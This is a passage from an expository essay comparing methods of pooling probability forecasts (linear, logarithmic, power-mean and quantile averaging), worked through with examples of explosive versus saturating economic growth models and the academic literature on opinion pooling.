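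If we assume that one model is right, though, the difference is unimportant. The saturating model's number applies only if that model is right, and in that case explosive growth is very unlikely either way. The extra confidence is not evidence about whether the model is right. A forecaster who has reason to think that only someone with excellent evidence would say one in a billion can give that source a larger weight in the linear pool, but must do so by judgement, because the formula does not adjust the weights.

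### Odd models and the floor they create

The linear pool's floor holds however strange the optimistic model is, which is a problem. Kyburg and Pittarelli's *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* describes an eccentric professor who is certain that Richard Nixon is an extraterrestrial and another professor who gives that no chance. With equal weights, the linear pool gives it a 50 percent chance. If the eccentric professor's weight is cut to 10 percent, the pooled probability is still 10 percent.

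Averaging log-odds does not help here, because each professor gives zero probability to everything the other considers possible, which leaves the logarithmic pool undefined. The sensible answer is still to give the odd professor no weight. A source that deserves no weight on one question can deserve some on another. Kyburg and Pittarelli suggest, perhaps jokingly, that people who believe in extraterrestrials on Earth may be good at keeping track of the celebrities they suspect.

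A commenter on Mennen's post raised the same problem with a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth person says one in ten. The linear pool is about 1 percent, which would make almost any ticket seem worth buying. The logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million, which is much closer to the truth.

Another commenter used the same numbers in a different example, in which ten people forecast whether a person will catch, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them calculate from the sequence's length that this is extremely unlikely. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The tenth person is right, but the logarithmic pool would give a probability too low to serve as a warning.

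No formula can distinguish these two cases from the numbers alone, so background knowledge has to enter through the weights. Because we know how lotteries work, we put the tenth person's chance of being right about the ticket far below 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to the floor under the probability of explosive growth. If the forecaster really believes the explosive model has a 10 percent chance of being right, a floor of 8 percent is correct. A forecaster who finds 8 percent absurd has given the model too much weight.

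### Calibrated forecasts and excess spread

Statisticians have a more technical complaint about the linear pool's calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Suppose an event has an even chance, and two forecasters each receive an independent tip that is right 80 percent of the time. Each forecasts 80 or 20 percent and is calibrated. When both say 80 percent, the event happens 94 percent of the time, because two tips are better evidence than one, but the linear pool still gives 80 percent.

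Hora proved in 2004 that a mixture of two calibrated forecasts, with some weight on each, is never calibrated, as Gneiting and Ranjan report in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) summarises their own finding that the mixture is overdispersed, meaning it spreads probability over too wide a range.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) includes a worked example with three interchangeable forecasters. The variance of their linear pool averages about 4.2, while the squared error of its central forecast averages only about 2.8. The two figures would match if the pool were calibrated. The pool is too wide for two reasons. Averaging cancels some of the forecasters' individual errors, so the combined central forecast is better than any one of theirs, and the pool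 also adds their disagreement to its own spread. Averaging the forecasts' quantiles instead gives a variance of 3.5, which is closer but still too high.

These results are hard to apply to growth because they assume that each forecast is calibrated, and nobody has a long enough record of century-long growth forecasts to check the calibration of either model. If the saturating model were calibrated, events to which it gave a one-in-a-million probability would happen about once in a million times. Unless the two models clashed extremely rarely, explosive growth would then almost never follow such a forecast, whatever probability the explosive model gave it, and the linear pool's 40 percent would be far too high.

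Extra spread can also be useful. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Hora found that linear pooling may improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. A bell curve for growth late this century with a standard deviation of 1.1 points may be overconfident. But the amount of spread the pool adds depends on how far apart the models are, not on how overconfident they have been, so it could be too much or too little. In 2010, Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a correction, the beta-transformed linear pool, which reshapes the pooled probabilities to restore calibration. Tuning it requires past forecasts and outcomes, and there are none for explosive growth.

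### What the weights have to mean

The argument from total probability works only if each weight is the probability that its model is right. People often choose weights for other reasons, such as a model's reputation, the care that went into it, or a wish to treat two research teams equally. A forecaster may admire Roodman's model for describing twelve thousand years with one equation and still see only a 5 percent chance that it describes the rest of this century. Since the model's probability of explosive growth is a little above 90 percent, it should contribute about 4.5 percentage points to the pooled probability. If the forecaster gave the two models equal weight out of admiration, it would contribute about 45.

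For this purpose, a model is "right", or "roughly correct" in Mennen's phrase, if its probability for the event in question is the one to believe. It does not have to be true in every detail, and Roodman's model cannot be, since it eventually produces infinite output.

The weights must also cover every possibility, so if both models could be wrong, that case needs its own weight and its own probability of explosive growth. If each model gets a weight of 40 percent, and the case where both are wrong gets a weight of 20 percent and a 10 percent chance of explosive growth, the pooled probability in the one-in-a-million example drops from 40 to 34 percent.

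*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* uses a bet to show how averaging only the two most extreme forecasts, without those in between, can lose money on average. A gambler knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 10 and 50 percent. To forecast two tosses, he averages the forecasts for a 10 percent coin and a 50 percent coin, which gives two heads a 13 percent chance and heads followed by tails a 17 percent chance. At prices that are fair by his own forecast, an opponent sells him a $100 ticket on two heads for $13 and buys from him a $150 ticket on heads then tails for $25.50.

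If the coin's true chance of heads is exactly 10 or 50 percent, neither side gains on average. At any value in between, the gambler loses, and at 30 percent he loses $10 a round. The average is therefore correct only if the true chance is one of the two extremes. A mixture of the two growth curves from the earlier example has a similar gap, since it assigns only about a 2 percent chance to growth between 10 and 20 percent. A forecaster who finds such growth plausible needs a third model that covers it.

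Each forecast must also assume that its own model is right, with no allowance for the others. Suppose an economist gives the explosive model a 10 percent chance of being right and therefore reports an 8 percent chance of explosive growth. Averaging that 8 percent equally with the explosive model's 80 percent gives 44 percent, which counts the explosive model twice. Many experts report overall judgements like this, so the argument from total probability does not apply directly to their forecasts.

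Finally, the forecaster has to average the chance of explosive growth over the whole period, not the yearly rates. Suppose one model gives explosive growth a 2 percent chance of starting in any year, and another gives it practically none. Over 75 years the first model implies a 78 percent chance, so with equal weights the pooled probability is 39 percent. Averaging the yearly rates first gives 1 percent a year, which compounds to 53 percent. The second calculation is wrong because it keeps the weights equal throughout. As Mennen explains for events of this kind, each year without explosive growth is evidence against the first model, so its weight should fall with each such year.

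## The case for averaging log-odds

Defenders of the logarithmic pool think it matters exactly how low a sceptic's probability is, because someone who gives a very low probability may know something the others don't. They also like how the pool handles new evidence, and it has done well in forecasting tournaments.

### What an insider knows

In Sevilla's example, an outsider who knows little about an event gives it a probability of 10 percent, and an insider with privileged information gives it one in 1,000. With equal weights, the linear pool is 5.05 percent and the logarithmic pool is 1.04 percent. If stronger information had led the insider to say one in 10,000, the linear pool would be 5.005 percent and the logarithmic pool 0.33 percent. The strength of the insider's evidence noticeably affects only the logarithmic pool.

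If the insider is reliable and anyone without the privileged information would start at the outsider's 10 percent, the right forecast is the insider's own 0.1 percent. Even the logarithmic pool is then about ten times too high, and the linear pool is about fifty times too high.

The insider may also be mistaken, in which case the right forecast is the outsider's 10 percent. By the law of total probability, the logarithmic pool's 1.04 percent is correct if the insider has a 9.5 percent chance of being mistaken. If the insider instead forecasts one in 10,000, the required chance is 3.2 percent, and for one in a million it is 0.3 percent. Averaging log-odds therefore amounts to trusting the insider more as the insider's forecast becomes more extreme.

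This is reasonable for a careful expert, but not for a growth model whose tiny number comes from a narrow bell curve.

In their paper on learning weights for the logarithmic pool, Neyman and Roughgarden explicitly assume that every expert is calibrated. Their algorithm adjusts the weights over a long series of forecasts, and its average log score approaches that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight.

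Without calibration, no algorithm can guarantee this. An expert with half the weight might assign almost no probability to an outcome that then occurs, and the pool's log score for that round can be so bad that perfect forecasts afterwards don't make up for it.

The guarantee still holds if the experts are only roughly calibrated, meaning that none of them understates an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor. A saturating model that gives explosive growth a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴² would fail this condition badly even if the true chance were one in a billion, because its estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 10¹³². Growth to 2100 also happens only once, so there is no series of forecasts from which to learn the weights.

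### Updating before or after pooling

The best-known theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it is externally Bayesian, meaning that updating each forecast on shared evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.

Suppose an explosive model gives explosive growth an 80 percent probability, a saturating model gives it 1 percent, and the two have equal weights. New evidence then arrives that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's odds by three, from 4 to 12 for the explosive model and from 1/99 to 1/33 for the saturating model.

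| | Explosive model | Saturating model | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 80% | 1% | 16.7% | 40.5% |
| Update each model, then pool | 92.3% | 2.9% | 37.6% | 47.6% |
| Pool, then update | | | 37.6% | 67.1% |

The logarithmic pool gives 37.6 percent whether the update on the evidence comes before or after pooling. The evidence adds the same amount, ln 3 or about 1.1, to both models' log-odds, so their weighted average rises by that amount too. The two orders agree only if the weights add up to one.

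The linear pool's result depends on whether the models are updated before or after pooling, because evidence of a given strength moves a middling probability much further than an extreme one. If each model is updated first, the evidence raises the explosive model's forecast by 12 percentage points and the saturating model's by 2, for an average of 7. If the evidence is applied directly to the pooled 40.5 percent, it adds almost 27. A finance ministry that used a linear pool with fixed weights could report 47.6 or 67.1 percent depending on whether the evidence arrived before or after its forecasting meeting.

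Christian Genest proved in 1984 that the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property under one further condition. As Roche (2019) states it in *Composite Bayesian inference*, the pooled value for an outcome must depend only on the values the forecasters give that outcome. The pooled values are then rescaled to sum to one, and the weights must also sum to one.

Without Genest's condition, other rules also have the property. Roche describes one in which the weights differ between outcomes, as long as they add up to one for each outcome. This rule breaks the condition because it compares every outcome with a reference outcome.

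In the earlier example with low, middle and explosive growth, the explosive model gave explosive growth a probability of 50 percent, the saturating model gave it 0.1 percent, and the logarithmic pool gave it 3.6 percent. Suppose a forecaster takes low growth as the reference and cuts the saturating model's weight to one tenth for explosive growth only. The pooled probability becomes 45 percent, and the rule is still externally Bayesian. The property therefore does not require a pooled probability near zero, because it leaves the weights open and the result depends mostly on them.

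### Bayesian model averaging

Defenders of the linear pool reply that the table's comparison is unfair because it keeps the weights fixed. If the weights are the probabilities that each model is right, evidence should change them too, because a model that assigned the evidence a high probability gains credibility.

Suppose the evidence had a probability of 0.6 if explosive growth is coming and 0.2 if it is not. The explosive model then gave the evidence a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.52. The saturating model gave it 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.204. Multiplying each weight of one half by these figures and rescaling gives the explosive model a weight of 71.8 percent and the saturating model 28.2 percent. The linear pool of the updated forecasts is

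0.718 × 92.3% + 0.282 × 2.9% = 67.1%

This is the same as pooling first and then updating. The procedure is Bayesian model averaging, a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities that each model is right, revised as evidence arrives. Only the ratio of 0.6 to 0.2 matters, so 0.9 and 0.3 would give the same weights and pooled forecast.

Both pools can therefore update consistently. The evidence justifies multiplying the odds by three, which takes the linear pool with revised weights from 0.68 to 2.04 and the logarithmic pool with fixed weights from 0.20 to 0.60. Their results differ because they started from different probabilities, 40.5 and 16.7 percent, and external Bayesianity gives no reason to prefer either starting point.

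In his exchange with Sevilla, Mennen argued that external Bayesianity counts against the logarithmic pool. The property requires the pool to keep its weights fixed when new evidence arrives, even if that evidence shows which forecaster understood the situation better. A forecaster who predicted the evidence should surely count for more afterwards than one who didn't.

The logarithmic pool loses the property when its weights change. With the revised weights of 71.8 and 28.2 percent, the pool of the updated forecasts is 69.0 percent instead of 37.6 percent. Its odds rise from 0.20 to 2.2, a factor of 11, when the evidence justifies a factor of three, because the evidence counts once through each model's forecast and again through the weights.

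A defender can answer that weights in a logarithmic pool measure general reliability and should change slowly, after a long record. This makes sense for weather models, which forecasters can test every day. But for growth to 2100, evidence from the next few decades will be the main way to find out which model is better, so a rule that ignores it loses much of the information that could distinguish the models. The past record already matters, since Bayesian model averaging would lower the weight of Roodman's model for overestimating recent growth.

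### Do rival growth models agree about evidence?

External Bayesianity also assumes that everyone agrees on how strong the evidence is. In the worked example, the evidence favours explosive growth by three to one under both models, which differ only in the prior probability they give it.

According to the appendix on pooling in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016), the property applies only to models that share one likelihood, meaning the probabilities of the data under each hypothesis, and differ in their prior distributions. It does not apply when combining several likelihoods that each come with their own data.

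Two economists who use the same growth model but start from different beliefs would fit the assumption well. An explosive model and a saturating model fit it badly because they differ on how the economy works. Under an explosive model that relies on AI to replace workers, as Davidson suggests, evidence that machines have taken over a large share of research work would be a strong sign of explosive growth. The same evidence would be irrelevant under a saturating model with no route from automation to faster growth.

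Suppose the evidence favours explosive growth by three to one under the explosive model and is neutral under the saturating model. Updating each model and then averaging their log-odds gives odds of √(12 × 1/99), or 0.35, which is a probability of 25.8 percent. There is no pool-first result to compare this with, because the models do not agree on a strength of evidence to apply to the pooled forecast, so the property on which the argument rests does not apply here.

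Bayesian model averaging still gives a definite answer, provided that each model assigns the evidence a probability. If the saturating model assigned it 0.3 whether or not explosive growth was coming, and the explosive model kept its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the explosive model's weight would rise to 63.4 percent and the pooled forecast to 58.9 percent. However, somebody has to extract those probabilities from models that economists did not build to forecast such things.

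Razo and Cohen (2026), in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, show that the right way to combine two distributions depends on how new information enters. If both inputs receive the same update and count as equally weighted opinions, consistency requires their geometric mean. If the inputs are separate factors and an update to one should pass through at full strength, the rule must be their product. In the automation example, only the explosive model updates, so the logarithmic pool's odds rise by a factor of √3, about 1.7, instead of three.

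They also consider a forecaster who adds no information. Such a forecaster should leave the other forecast unchanged, which happens when the odds are multiplied but not when their geometric mean is taken. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which a calibrated expert gives 0.1 percent and another gives 50, and they defend the logarithmic pool's 3 percent on the grounds that the 50 percent forecast carries no evidence either way. By that standard, if it carries none, the pooled forecast should stay at 0.1 percent.

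### The link with the log score

Another argument for the logarithmic pool is based on how one scores forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match pooling rules to proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. They match the logarithmic pool to the log score, and the linear pool to the quadratic score, which penalizes the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as one or zero).

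Suppose that instead of pooling the forecasts, we pick one model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and adopt its forecast. Pooling improves on the expected score of this random choice by an amount that can depend on whether explosive growth happens. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the pool matching the scoring rule is the only forecast that maximizes the smaller of the two possible improvements, and that it makes them equal.

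With equal weights, forecasts of 80 percent and one in a million combine to 40 percent in the linear pool and 0.2 percent in the logarithmic pool, as shown in the table.

| Improvement over picking a model at random | Explosive growth happens | It does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, logarithmic pool | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Log score, linear pool | 6.10 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic score, logarithmic pool | −0.48 | 0.32 |
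| Quadratic score, linear pool | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Under the log score, the logarithmic pool guarantees an improvement of 0.80, while the linear pool guarantees only 0.29. Someone who uses the log score and wants the best worst-case result should choose the logarithmic pool.

This recommendation is weaker than it sounds. The linear pool's log score is 0.51 lower than the logarithmic pool's if explosive growth doesn't happen and 5.3 higher if it does, so its expected score is better whenever the true chance of explosive growth is above about 9 percent. A forecaster who thinks the two models are equally likely to be right puts that chance at 40 percent. The theorem assumes nothing about which outcome is more likely, so it can't show that the logarithmic pool's 0.2 percent is the more accurate forecast.

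The choice of score also depends on a judgement about which differences in probability matter. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that someone who uses the log score treats probabilities of 1 percent and 0.1 percent as quite different, while someone who uses the quadratic score treats them as very similar. An insurer who sells cover against rare disasters needs to distinguish them, because a tenfold error in the probability is a tenfold error in the fair price. For a government deciding whether to prepare for explosive growth, the difference between 40 and 0.2 percent matters, but the difference between one in a million and one in a billion hardly ever will.

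### Log-odds as a measure of evidence

The logarithmic pool also has an interpretation in terms of evidence. Bayes' rule is additive in log-odds:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + ln [P(evidence | event) / P(evidence | no event)]

The last term measures how strongly the evidence favours the event. If several forecasters share a prior probability and each sees some evidence, their average log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the average strength of their evidence. In his thesis, Neyman describes the logarithmic pool as the forecast of a hypothetical expert who received evidence of average strength.

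He then asks the obvious question, which is why anyone should average evidence instead of adding it up. Adding is exactly right when the forecasters share a prior and their evidence is independent once the outcome is given, a result that *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) also uses as its starting point. The prior must then count only once, so its odds come out of the product:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂) / prior odds

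For forecasts of 80 and 1 percent, the combined answer depends heavily on the shared prior.

| Shared prior | Evidence behind the 80% | Evidence behind the 1% | Adding the evidence | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 to 1 for | 99 to 1 against | 3.9% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 36 to 1 for | 11 to 1 against | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 396 to 1 for | none | 80% | 16.7% |

If the prior probability of explosive growth was 1 percent, a saturating model that still gives 1 percent adds no evidence, and the combined forecast should be the explosive model's 80 percent. If the prior was 50 percent, the saturating model's forecast reflects much stronger evidence than the explosive model's. The logarithmic pool is the same in every row because averaging log-odds cancels out the prior. That is convenient when nobody knows the prior, but it means the pool gives the same result whether a model's low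 forecast reflects strong evidence or just the prior.

Averaging makes more sense when the evidence overlaps. Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from zero to one. Two forecasters who each see one flip come up heads both give a 2/3 chance that the next flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 3/4. Roche makes the general point that using weights that add up to one amounts to assuming the greatest possible redundancy between sources, and so tends to produce cautious forecasts.

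A formula in Neyman's thesis covers the cases between these two. It applies when each forecaster sees a noisy signal with normally distributed errors and the prior is 50 percent. The log-odds of the best pooled forecast are then a weighted sum of the forecasters' log-odds. For two equally reliable forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, each weight is 1/(1 + ρ). Each weight is therefore one when the errors are independent, which means adding the log-odds, and one half when the errors are perfectly correlated, which gives the ordinary logarithmic pool.

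This is a problem for using the logarithmic pool to settle disagreements. Equally reliable forecasters whose errors are perfectly correlated have seen the same signal, so they give the same probability. Any real disagreement between equally reliable forecasters means their evidence differs, so the weights should add up to more than one. An 80 percent forecast and a one-in-a-million forecast can't both come from the same evidence under one shared model, so the argument from overlap does not cover them.

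*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes another case in which the logarithmic pool is exactly right. Two sources have independent evidence and a prior of one half, but both are overconfident and report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. A source whose evidence supports odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1. Averaging the two reported log-odds gives the sum of the log-odds that the evidence supports, which is the correct answer.

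For the growth forecasts, this would mean that the explosive model's odds should have been 2 instead of 4, and the saturating model's about one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Combining the corrected odds gives 0.2 percent, the same as the logarithmic pool. Growth models may well be overconfident, but nothing suggests that they all exaggerate their log-odds by a factor of two. Tammet and colleagues show that if one source exaggerates more than the other, its log-odds should get a proportionately smaller weight. A saturating model that turned a justified one in a thousand into 10⁻¹⁴² would have exaggerated its log-odds by a factor of about 47, so its weight should be about 1/47.

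### Recent philosophical work on geometric pooling

Philosophers usually call logarithmic pooling "geometric pooling", and some have defended it as a way to learn from other people's opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg discuss Baccelli and Stewart's 2023 defence, which concerns people who share a prior and then rule out different possibilities by observation.

A coin toss example shows the appeal. Before a coin is tossed twice, two people each give a 1/3 chance to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed result. One then sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Together they know that the result is heads then tails, and the geometric pool of their updated probabilities gives it 100 percent. The linear pool gives it only 1/3 and puts the rest on two heads and two tails, each of which one of them has ruled out.

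In this setting, the veto is a strength, because a zero from someone who has seen that a possibility is false should override the forecasts of everyone who hasn't looked. Baccelli and Stewart prove that the geometric pool always matches the result of updating the shared prior on everyone's evidence, as long as the pool covers every detailed state of the world.

Pettigrew and Weisberg raise three objections. First, other rules pass the same test, including harmonic pooling and a rule that looks only at which possibilities the other person has ruled out. Second, when the two people start from different priors, the geometric pool mixes their priors as well as their evidence, which someone who wants only the other's evidence may not welcome. Third, the method requires the other person's probability for every detailed state. Those probabilities would be enough to work out the person's evidence,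 so it would be easier to ask what they saw.

More fundamentally, the defence does not carry over to a saturating model's near-zero probability of explosive growth by 2100. Nobody has observed that such growth will not happen. The probability comes from the model's assumptions and from past data, and another economist can reasonably reject the assumptions while accepting the data.

Pettigrew and Weisberg think geometric pooling does better when people share their probabilities for hypotheses about an underlying chance. For example, if one person sees 70 heads in 100 flips, another sees 30 heads in a different 100, and both start with every bias equally likely, the linear pool has two humps, near 30 and 70 percent, with almost nothing at 50. The geometric pool has one hump at 50 percent, where all 200 flips together would put it, but the hump is too wide because the pool is equivalent to seeing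 50 heads in only 100 flips.

Multiplying the two distributions would use all the evidence, but it double-counts some of it if people pool repeatedly. Suppose two people each flip the coin once, pool, flip again and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails both times. Multiplication counts the first pair of flips twice, so the final opinions reflect a heads rate of 1/3 instead of the true 1/4. Geometric pooling keeps the rate at 1/4, although it understates the number of flips. This advantage matters in practice for experts who read each other's forecasts and revise their own, as growth economists do.

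The loss of evidence grows with the size of the group. Igor Douven's simulations found that groups of 50 people who pooled geometrically had more accurate beliefs if they overreacted to their own coin flips than if they followed Bayes' rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that geometric pooling among 50 people scales each person's evidence down to one fiftieth, so overreacting restores some of what the pooling removes. Ideally, each person would treat one flip as if it were 50. In groups of five, where pooling removes less, overreacting in the way Douven suggested did not help.

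Whether the coin example supports a single-peaked growth forecast depends on how the two models differ. The two people in the example share a theory of the coin but have seen different samples, so a value between their estimates best explains all the flips. The explosive and saturating models are based on different theories of what drives growth, and the data can favour a rate between theirs only if some theory predicts one.

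## Choosing by type of forecast, and rules between the two averages

Koliander and colleagues state that no pooling rule is universally accepted or best in every setting. Neyman and Roughgarden, who mostly work with the logarithmic pool, want the choice to depend on context, especially on the score used to judge the forecasts. Several writers think the right average depends on whether the forecasters share a theory but have seen different data, or have seen the same data but hold different theories. Others use rules that lie between the two averages.

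### Sevilla's flowchart

Sevilla averages log-odds by default, but he later drew a flowchart of exceptions. Its main distinction is between forecasts from people and forecasts from models. If the forecasts are all-things-considered views, meaning that each person has already weighed every argument and model they know, he averages the log-odds. If they come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, he averages the probabilities, because at most one model can be right. His example is a pair of forecasts for when transformative AI will arrive, one assuming it will come from transformer-like methods, the technology behind today's language models, and the other assuming it will come from emulated beings.

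An explosive model and a saturating model make mutually exclusive assumptions about what drives growth, so the flowchart leads to the linear pool. In the 80 percent example, that pool gives 40 percent.

One reader objected that the distinction between models and people's judgements is blurred, since judgements are models of a kind and the assumptions of two models can partly overlap. Sevilla tentatively replied that the choice depends on how far the forecasters are looking at different information. On this view, averaging probabilities suits models that divide the possibilities between them without overlap, and averaging log-odds suits people who each combine information from separate sources.

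Another reader's estimates of extinction risk spanned many orders of magnitude because he had fitted different probability curves to the same data. He had used the median. Sevilla would have reported both the median and the mean, but he preferred the mean because it shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the possibility of a fat-tailed curve, on which extreme outcomes are not very rare, and that the priority is to rule that curve out. Growth forecasts have the same structure, so a linear pool of 40 percent is a reason to find out whether the explosive model is right.

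Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, instead divide the cases by what information the forecasters have. They recommend the logarithmic pool when forecasters have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, and multiplying the probabilities when each forecaster's information is private, apart from some common background. They defend the linear pool only as a fair procedure, for example for a committee that must represent all its members, not as a way to get closer to the truth.

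This is compatible with the flowchart's advice for the two growth models, even though economists can fit both to the same historical record. Dietrich and List base their case for the logarithmic pool on external Bayesianity, and they assume that forecasters may disagree about prior probabilities but agree on what new information shows. The two growth models imply different readings of the same new information, as the automation example showed.

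### Which kind of forecast is each growth input?

Roodman's fitted model gives a probability of more than 90 percent by assuming that its equation is correct, so the figure does not account for the possibility that growth now follows another rule. The same is true of a saturating model's near-zero forecast.

An economist's judgement is an all-things-considered view only if the economist has given the rival models some weight. An economist who simply reports their own model's output has given a model forecast, even if the questionnaire labels it a judgement. To check, one can ask what weight the economist gave to the explosive model and whether the forecast would change if that weight changed.

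A survey average is already a pool, so it is neither a judgement nor a model. The people who ran the survey chose the pooling rule. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) lists the 2018 growth survey by Christensen and colleagues among the studies that average quantiles. That rule can hide a minority who expect very fast growth, as a later example shows. Applying the flowchart to a survey therefore requires the individual answers.

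### Two forecasters who share two models

Growth forecasts are often combined in two stages. People draw on models to make their forecasts, and someone then combines those forecasts. Suppose again that the explosive model gives explosive growth a probability of 80 percent and the saturating model gives it one in a million. Two forecasters know both models. One thinks the explosive model has a 40 percent chance of being right and so forecasts 32 percent. The other gives it a 5 percent chance and forecasts 4 percent.

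| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Average the two forecasters' probabilities | 18% |
| Average the two forecasters' log-odds | 12.3% |
| Average the two models' log-odds, with the forecasters' average weight of 22.5% on the explosive model | 0.003% |

The first two results lie between the two forecasts, and the gap between them reflects an ordinary disagreement about how far to trust the explosive model. The third is about 1,300 times lower than the more sceptical person's forecast. If the saturating model's probability falls from one in a million to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴², the first two results do not change, but the third falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

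There is a good argument for averaging log-odds at the second stage. The forecasters agree about what each model implies and differ only in the prior weight they give it, which is the situation where external Bayesianity is a sensible requirement. Taken literally, the argument supports pooling the weights rather than the final forecasts. Averaging the weights of 40 and 5 percent in log-odds gives 15.8 percent, and 80 percent of that is 12.6 percent, close to the 12.3 percent in the table.

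The flowchart works here because both people have hedged. Suppose a third forecaster is certain that the saturating model is right and reports a probability of one in a million. The logarithmic pool of the three falls to 0.27 percent, while the linear pool is 12 percent. If the third person instead leaves the explosive model a 1 percent chance and reports 0.8 percent, the logarithmic pool is 5.1 percent and the linear pool 12.3 percent. That 1 percent allowance for error raises the logarithmic pool by a factor of 19. Before averaging people's log-odds, it is worth checking that none of them has just passed on a model's output.

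### Power means

Some rules lie between the two averages. The best-known family is the power mean, which Koliander and colleagues call Hölder pooling. For each outcome, one raises the probabilities to a power α, takes their weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/α:

(w₁p₁^α + w₂p₂^α)^(1/α)

One then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the linear pool when α is 1 and approaches the logarithmic pool as α approaches zero.

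With α = ½, equal weights, and forecasts of 80 percent and exactly zero for explosive growth, the average of √0.8 and √0 is 0.447, which squared is 0.2. For ordinary growth, the average of √0.2 and √1 is 0.724, which squared is 0.524. Dividing 0.2 by the sum of the two results, 0.2 + 0.524, gives a pooled probability of explosive growth of 27.6 percent.

| Exponent α | 80% and one in a million | 80% and zero |
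|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear pool) | 40% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 27.7% | 27.6% |
| 1/4 | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.6% | 0.17% |
| Approaching 0 (logarithmic pool) | 0.2% | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.0006% | 0 |

With any positive exponent α, a zero from one model only removes that model's term from the sum, so the other model still sets a minimum for the pooled probability. Before rescaling, the explosive model's 80 percent is multiplied by (½)^(1/α), which is one half for the linear pool (α = 1), one quarter for α = ½ and about one thousandth for α = 1/10. A small α can therefore make the minimum too low to matter.

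*Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses α = ½ to combine distributions in a machine-learning system that handles several kinds of data. This exponent corresponds to the Hellinger distance, which is the same in both directions, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Koliander and colleagues show that each power mean minimises its own average divergence from the inputs, and that swapping the direction of the divergence replaces α with 1 − α, which leaves ½ unchanged. This symmetry is a mathematical reason to choose the midpoint, but it is unrelated to growth or to how reliable the models are.

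The compromise also loses the main advantage of each pool. A power mean's answer, unlike the linear pool's, depends on how the forecaster groups the outcomes. With α = ½, pooling the two normal curves from the earlier example gives a 38.5 percent probability of explosive growth, while pooling the yes-or-no forecasts gives 27.6 percent. This exponent favors outcomes to which both models give a reasonable probability. In the yes-or-no version, the models give ordinary growth probabilities of 20 and 100 percent, so it gains. The full curves hardly overlap, because most of the explosive curve's ordinary growth lies between 20 and 30 percent a year and nearly all of the saturating curve lies below 5, so ordinary growth gains little.

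The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether updating comes before or after pooling, a property that power means also lose. For example, if two forecasts put the probability of explosive growth at 80 and 1 percent, and new evidence favours it by three to one, the power mean with α = ½ gives 58.8 percent when pooling comes first and 44.6 percent when updating comes first.

Counting the properties a pooling rule loses can be misleading, though. In Koliander and colleagues' comparison of twelve properties, the rule that satisfies the most (ten) is to adopt one fixed forecaster's opinion and ignore everyone else's.

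A more practical problem is that power means can greatly reduce the effect of small weights. If a forecaster gives the explosive model a 5 percent chance of being right, the linear pool gives explosive growth a probability of 4 percent. The power mean with α = ½ roughly squares the weight and gives a probability of 0.2 percent. A forecaster who means the weights as probabilities should not use this power mean.

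### Averaging quantiles

A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, so the median is the 50 percent quantile. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the two forecasts' medians and does the same for every other quantile. It therefore averages growth rates at a given probability, whereas the linear pool averages probabilities at a given growth rate.

Averaging the quantiles of normal curves gives a normal curve whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs. The saturating curve (mean 2.1, standard deviation 1.1) and the explosive curve (mean 40, standard deviation 12) combine into a curve with a mean of 21.05 and a standard deviation of 6.55. Thirty percent growth is 1.37 standard deviations above that mean, so explosive growth has a probability of 8.6 percent.

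According to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, the two methods always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives a lower variance. In the example, both means are about 21 percent, but the spread is 6.55 points when averaging quantiles and about 21 points when averaging probabilities. The 2026 review *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* says this is because the linear pool preserves disagreement, while averaging quantiles cancels it as though it were sampling error.

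Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, use that distinction to choose a rule when there is no track record. They simulated an epidemic with four models that differed in how fast the disease spread. Two assumed that immunity wears off and two that it lasts. This assumption strongly affected the total number of cases in a year, and for that total the linear pool beat averaged quantiles in 84 percent of the simulated outcomes, because averaging quantiles put a peak of probability between the two possibilities.

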